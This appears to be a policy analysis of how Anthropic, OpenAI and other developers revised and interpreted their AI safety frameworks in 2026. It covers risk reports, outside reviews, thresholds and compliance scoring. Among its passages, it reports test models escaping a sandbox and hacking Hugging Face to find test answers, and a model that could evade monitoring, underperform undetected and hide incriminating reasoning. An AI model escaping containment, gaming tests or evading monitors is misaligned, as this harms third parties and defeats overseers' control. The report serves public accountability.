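Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause as promised and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise, openly explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, and they had never thought a pause likely. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

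Their approval is conditional because Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked it to make more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of safety staffing. They conclude that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

### The first risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0 of the policy. The *Risk Report* (2026) is about a hundred pages long and rates four dangers. Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its models and from help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from help with new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal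 cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Anyone could buy access to Claude Opus 4.6 and give it long programming tasks, and Anthropic had published test results in the model's system card. Outsiders could not see how Anthropic's staff used the model, what the company's monitoring of that use had found, or how well it protected the weights. The cost-benefit conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's own opinion that its influence is good. The table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted.

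Anthropic's rating for automated research depended heavily on evidence it had not made public. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on most tests of its ability to work alone, so the company's five-page argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025. Anthropic now gave it the survey questions and other internal material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey:

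- On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 2 per cent and someone who thought it was 45 per cent would have given the same answer.
- The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
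- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model.

The system card mentioned the five, but only METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

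METR agreed with the rating but rejected the argument for it. It thought the risk was very low because of its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It also pointed out that the argument overlooked AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction, which could speed up research enormously without ever completely replacing a researcher.

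Anthropic left the evidence out of this part of the report rather than redacting it, and METR did not review whether the omission was justified. Version 3.0 did not require an outside review of models at this level, so the company arranged this one as a pilot. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that took account of the corrections METR expected. METR (2026) published both in May and recommended the first to readers.

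The review checked one short part of the report. METR did not examine the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, where it lacks expertise.

### The policy after version 3.0

Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026:

- Version 3.1 stated that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, and clarified the threshold for automated research.
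- Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, which now concerns models that can replace the few experts able to develop them.
- Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, changed the research threshold again. It also required Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where the company had earlier promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

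Under version 3.4, a developer crosses the research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

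The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without the tools, and they keep it at its old speed, then AI has doubled the speed compared with a world without it. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress has not accelerated. The explanation is coherent, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when the company was getting close to it.

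How close Anthropic's models had come to the threshold of doubling the pace of progress became a matter of dispute. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed AI speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

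METR had seen much more than in the spring but could share less. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious safety reason, but a company would also want to remove such information for commercial reasons. The reviewers could state their conclusions and say which evidence they had to leave out, but readers could not follow the argument from that evidence to the conclusions.

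Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

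Both statements can be true, but together they leave a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. At the threshold, Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or from the models themselves.

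Later that month, the company suspended the general release of new advanced models and delayed a training run, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented such steps as voluntary. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. It now took some of the steps that promise was meant to secure, but on terms it could set and end itself.

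### Safeguards kept and promises revised

The ASL-3 protections are the strongest evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. Anthropic built them as the policy required, kept them through five later revisions, and still promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It is harder to prove that the policy was the cause. Other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, so Anthropic might have done so without a written promise, though perhaps later.

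Safeguards are also harder to maintain in practice than on paper. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, admitted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. The classifier gap was already open in February, when Anthropic's first report rated the misalignment risk "very low but not negligible", but readers of that report could not have known about it.

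Anthropic's promises about what it would do later have held up less well. The company dropped its commitments to define ASL-4 tests in advance, to protect against sophisticated insiders and to make an affirmative case, each when the commitment was about to apply or might soon have applied. It published an explanation each time, and none is absurd. Mowshowitz now expects that when a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would accept looser rules if the evidence for them were good, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them when a release is pending.

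The declaration of November 2026 is some evidence against his prediction, since Anthropic could have gone on describing the threshold as nearly met. But declaring it had much lighter consequences than it would have had before February. The roadmap has a similar weakness as a test of constraint. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished on 6 October. The work was real and completed early, but Anthropic had chosen the goal and judged the result itself.

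Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what has changed. No notice period applies, so Anthropic can lawfully loosen a rule in the week before the rule would bind it, as it did in May 2025. It covers its statutory duties in a separate compliance document.

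## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the disputes over its meaning

Anthropic changed several of its published rules shortly before they would have applied. OpenAI appears to have left the text of its safety framework unchanged from April 2025 until after one of its models had reached the framework's highest level. The disputes were about what the text meant, and OpenAI interpreted the rules it had written.

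### What the thresholds trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

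In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With no person involved, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about.
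- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A High rating obliges OpenAI to protect the model against theft and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by its own staff, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives people or acts against its developers' intentions. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs. The framework describes possible safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

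The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, allowed the company to develop a model further only if its risk scored High or lower after safeguards. The halt in the 2025 version instead ends once OpenAI has written a standard. The 2025 version separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, but gives no measure of what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better than the old, but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

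OpenAI also decides whether it has met these requirements. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own in that area, but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival did, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". But the Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore reduce the safeguards required in an ordinary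 assessment, without an announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have relied on the escape clause in the disputes of 2026.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, so the company could no longer rule this out and applied the rating as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

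The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that this broke the company's commitments, which SB 53 had made binding in California the month before. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, in a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High rating in cybersecurity always required these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when the hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, with nobody directing it. OpenAI had no evidence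 that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards were not required.

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in a different column from the duty:

- Under the risks of a High model, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks.
- Under the safeguards for a High model, it wrote that large-scale internal deployment requires safeguards against misalignment. It did not mention autonomy.

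A critic can point out that the drafters used the safeguards column to limit the duty to large-scale internal deployment, and could have limited it to autonomous models there too if they had wanted to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Other parts of the framework give OpenAI's reading some support. The company chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, and a model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to sabotage its developer. An appendix on misalignment lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show the risk is low enough. Both sides could cite another table, which calls for a misalignment report on any model with a High rating but presents the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

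The appendix helps OpenAI less than it seems to. The critics read the duty as applying to every High model, and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI reads the duty as arising only when there is evidence that the model has autonomy. The readings differ in who bears the burden of proof, which was decisive because the evidence was poor. The framework suggests tests of long-range autonomy as proof that a model lacks it. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

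OpenAI therefore treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was a capable hacker because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model was not autonomous, which it could not rule out either. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same card. OpenAI reported that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had observed it making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored it 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging another model when instructed to, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do.

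OpenAI told *Fortune* that the results of its substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had also been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and had found little sign of misalignment. But it acknowledged that this monitoring worked after the fact and would not have been adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires. If the critics were right about what the framework required, OpenAI had nearly conceded that it had not complied.

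The critics' reading is slightly better, but the danger from this model was probably small. OpenAI's timing is harder to defend, because it noticed the problem before the release and could have amended the framework first, as the Midas Project argued it should have. Instead, it promised to clarify the point in a later version. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

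### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked another company. It had been testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on a set of hacking exercises, and had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The models broke out of the test environment, used a zero-day exploit to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

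They had reportedly begun trying to escape on 9 July, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In it, OpenAI explained that it had rated Sol High rather than Critical in cybersecurity because the model had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in the company's tests.

Several critics thought the attack had disproved this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), for a second *Fortune* article, that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, since they had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-day exploits together.

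Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The condition on zero-day exploits requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels". If this means a model must be able to produce every kind, including the most severe, the attack may not have been enough. Johnston's example of a more severe kind was an exploit that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. The condition also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, which one weekend's attack on one company hardly establishes.

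None of this affects the other condition, on end-to-end attacks, which is enough by itself for a Critical rating and does not depend on severity or the number of targets. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had devised the plan themselves in pursuit of a general goal, and they carried it out from beginning to end. It is less clear whether the attack was "novel" and its target "hardened", because OpenAI defined neither word in the framework. Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target. OpenAI's own test environment, which was supposed to contain models while they practised hacking, is a better candidate, but their escape could be evidence that it was not hardened enough.

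Two other possible defences fail under the framework. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that it had reduced the models' refusals and that they therefore behaved differently from its customers' version, because the framework requires it to measure ability with a version that hardly ever refuses. It also could not rely on its earlier tests, in which Sol had failed to complete such attacks. It had promised to treat any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a successful attack in the real world is stronger evidence of ability than a failed one in a laboratory.

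On this evidence, the attack probably met the condition on end-to-end attacks, although a cautious reader could wait for proof that the targets were hardened. OpenAI did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether the models had met the Critical standard. It promised a technical report and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. In August it repeated that it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but the announcement did not explain why the attack had not changed that rating.

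The critics' second complaint drew on the dispute in February, when OpenAI had said that safeguards against misalignment became necessary once a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. Johnston argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had both, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It could have answered that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", so the duty did not apply. That reading of the text may be correct, but it would mean that the duty did not cover a setting where the danger it was meant to address arose.

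### Astra and the missing Critical standard

On 7 August OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could no longer rule this out after tests over the previous few days. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The framework's instruction for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its work but not all of it, as it described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a later post:

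- Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume.
- It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer.
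- From 7 August it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of these tasks were still waiting.

Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra until a Critical standard existed, but OpenAI continued any training and testing that met its new rules. OpenAI could reply that the halt was not yet due, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In February, however, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level.

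OpenAI has a better reply in the wording of the rule, which says the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" the safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls at the same time as its doubts about Astra, so it could claim that the halt had ended for any work that complied with them. This is a fair reading, but it lets a company satisfy the rule almost immediately by publishing a list of safeguards, whereas the purpose of a halt is presumably to give the company time to find out which ones work.

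OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of Astra, isolated the computers on which it ran, and tested each new version for misalignment before letting staff use it. It monitored every run in which Astra used tools, including the model's written reasoning, and required staff to stop a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But these measures covered only one model, and OpenAI did not turn them into a general standard for the Critical level in the framework. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. It had expected to do this before any model reached the Critical level, but appears not to have done so by the time Astra came out.

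OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Without expert guidance, Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI's experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

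OpenAI could have found grounds for keeping Astra's rating at High. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw it solve 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had given a similar reason in July for rating GPT-5.6 below Critical. This time it gave more weight to its own experts' tests and chose the stricter rating. So it did not always interpret the framework to its own advantage, though the Critical rating was less of a burden by then, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

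### How OpenAI explained the release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after it confirmed the rating. It justified the release by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a phrase from its framework. It supported this with evidence about the two ways Astra could cause a disaster.

The first was that criminals or hostile governments could use it. In tests with prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, before extending them to approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration exploit under its ordinary settings, but 92 per cent under those for approved defenders. The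 first users were a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked, as the earlier models had. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and planted targets that a model could break into instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in tests did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

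OpenAI also published evidence against its own case in its *Safety overview* (2026), which reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These findings matter because monitoring was one of the main safeguards. In February, OpenAI had judged monitoring inadequate for a formal report on safeguards if it ran alongside a model without blocking its actions. Astra's monitoring for customers also ran alongside the model, but it could automatically pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warned that harmful actions could still occur before the monitoring intervened.

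Readers can learn much from this account about what Astra can do and what might go wrong, but not how much remaining risk OpenAI considered acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release based on a longer, confidential report, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised the company for disclosing facts against its interest, but observed that Critical was "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI".

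### What the text constrained

Without the published table, nobody could have accused OpenAI of missing a safeguard in February, and the company would not have had to explain itself. The explanation that excused it from a duty in February committed it to the same duty in September. By Schauer's argument, a company that says a duty depends on autonomy has accepted that the duty applies once a model is autonomous. Johnston used the February explanation this way in July. In September, OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card that, given the model's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously", the framework required safeguards even for internal use.

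The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to apply its definitions whenever outsiders thought they fitted. In July OpenAI declined to say whether the models that had attacked Hugging Face were Critical. The only official answer was the rating it had given GPT-5.6 before the attack became public. A court would have had to rule on the meaning of "hardened" and "novel", but OpenAI could leave the words unexplained and move on to its next model.

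It is harder to tell how far the framework changed what OpenAI did. The two-week pause came after a serious and embarrassing attack, and many companies would have paused some work even without a written policy. The clearest effect was a narrower one. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and, citing the possible rating, extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. This was a demanding measure, and it followed from a category that OpenAI had defined years before it had such a model.

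The framework therefore limited what OpenAI did, but it limited what the company could say more. Its specific terms had the most effect. OpenAI had to explain why it had not applied the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and it treated the possibility of a Critical rating as a reason to change its conduct. "Sufficiently minimize" had almost no effect, since OpenAI alone judged what was sufficient, and "halt further development" did not stop all work on the one model that reached the level. OpenAI's authority to interpret its own words is secure only while nobody else can rule on them, and California has since sued the company over its published assurances.

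## How far other developers have followed

Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite and interpret their own promises, but neither could make its practice a de facto standard alone. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. In 2026, the leading developers weakened the most demanding promises in their frameworks.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on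 the same issues came into force.

The July promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could release a model as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-4 without applying them. In September the White House changed the threshold to each signatory's own best model. It did not set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

The British and South Korean governments obtained a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), signatories would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

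The Seoul text, as the institute summarises it, makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each signatory chooses its own thresholds, and may define them by "other relevant risk factors". A company could therefore call a model's risk intolerable only if the model adds a lot to the risk that competitors already create. It could then go ahead with a dangerous model and still claim to have kept its promise.

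Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before it. Magic and Naver followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs in 2025, mostly in the weeks before the Paris deadline. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished it in August 2025. Several signatories, including IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had published no framework by the end of 2025. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

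DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. They and Z.ai instead cite a set of Chinese commitments, last updated in July 2025, which asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and put a named leader in charge of AI safety. None of the three has published its own framework showing how it does this.

Developers that already had frameworks made them longer in 2026. Meta issued a new version in April that covers loss of control over AI systems, and Google DeepMind revised its framework the same month. The Future of Life Institute linked these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If the developers were responding to those deadlines, the updates are weaker evidence of a voluntary standard. The International Court of Justice discounted state practice for a similar reason in the North Sea case, because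 many of the states were presumably applying a treaty.

### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They asked each question about all sixteen signatories. A company scored a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the question described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

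The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

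A company that scored zero on that commitment may still have protected its weights, because the scores measure how well companies publicly accounted for their promises, not how well they kept them. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

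The high scores are ambiguous too, because a company that had been paying outsiders to find flaws since 2022 would earn a point for it even though the White House commitments hadn't changed what it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done it anyway. Such a report would be a full self-compliance account, but most companies never published one for the White House commitments.

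In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed companies' promises rather than their conduct. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them and treats them, and who is in charge.

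Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Developers have therefore been selective in what they copy from each other. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

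Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, including decisions to pause development. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause when a model reaches some threshold, the company complies whether or not it pauses. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept, and they often relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Many promised to develop safeguards later rather than naming them in advance. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

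The low totals partly reflect the choice of standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. The study credits any commitment written into a framework, regardless of its quality, and does not count what a company does beyond its written commitments. These limitations do not weaken the finding about vague wording, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

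### Promises withdrawn

Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the institute's 2026 index, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba were close to failing, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous levels. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best-known case. One reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another found the same weakness in every developer's framework: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

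OpenAI's framework began allowing the company to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival in April 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. But Anthropic had already widened its own escape clause to cover less careful competitors in October 2024. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied that clause, and both companies faced the same competitive pressure. Either way, leading developers adopted the exception along with the promise.

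In a comment published with the index, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies had once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim about future releases is too strong. The companies reserved the right to go ahead when rivals are careless, which is not the same as planning to release models they know to be unsafe, and OpenAI later held back work on Astra for security reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

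The institute also campaigns. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These choices may have lowered some grades, but the weakened pledges are in the companies' published frameworks.

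### Four practices compared

The North Sea test of "extensive and virtually uniform" practice also helps show, by analogy, whether developers have a de facto standard. The table applies it to the nine developers in the index, using the institute's evidence up to June 2026 and later events at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Publishes a safety framework | Publishes a risk assessment at release | Halts when safeguards fail | Accepts outside review |
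|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Dropped its general promise in February 2026; delayed a training run in November | Outside tests; METR reviewed part of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Promises to halt at the Critical level; paused some work in July and August 2026 | Outside tests |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, partly by reference to an earlier model | Weakened its promise; no known halt | Outside tests |
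| Meta | Yes, since 2025 | Yes | Weakened its promise; no known halt | Outside tests |
| xAI | Yes, since 2025 | In part | Signed at Seoul, but its framework lets benefits outweigh risks | None mentioned |
| Z.ai | No, though it signed at Seoul | No | Seoul promise only | None, by its own account |
| Mistral | No, though it signed at Seoul | No | Seoul promise only | None mentioned |
| Alibaba | No | No | No known promise | None mentioned |
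| DeepSeek | No | No | No known promise | None mentioned |

Publishing a framework comes closest to passing the test. All five American-owned developers in the index do it, as do several smaller companies outside it. It is probably a de facto standard among these companies, because one that refused would now have to explain itself. It is not a worldwide standard, because none of the three Chinese developers does it, and a rule on advanced models would specially affect them as much as anyone. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared also differ greatly in what they commit a company to do.

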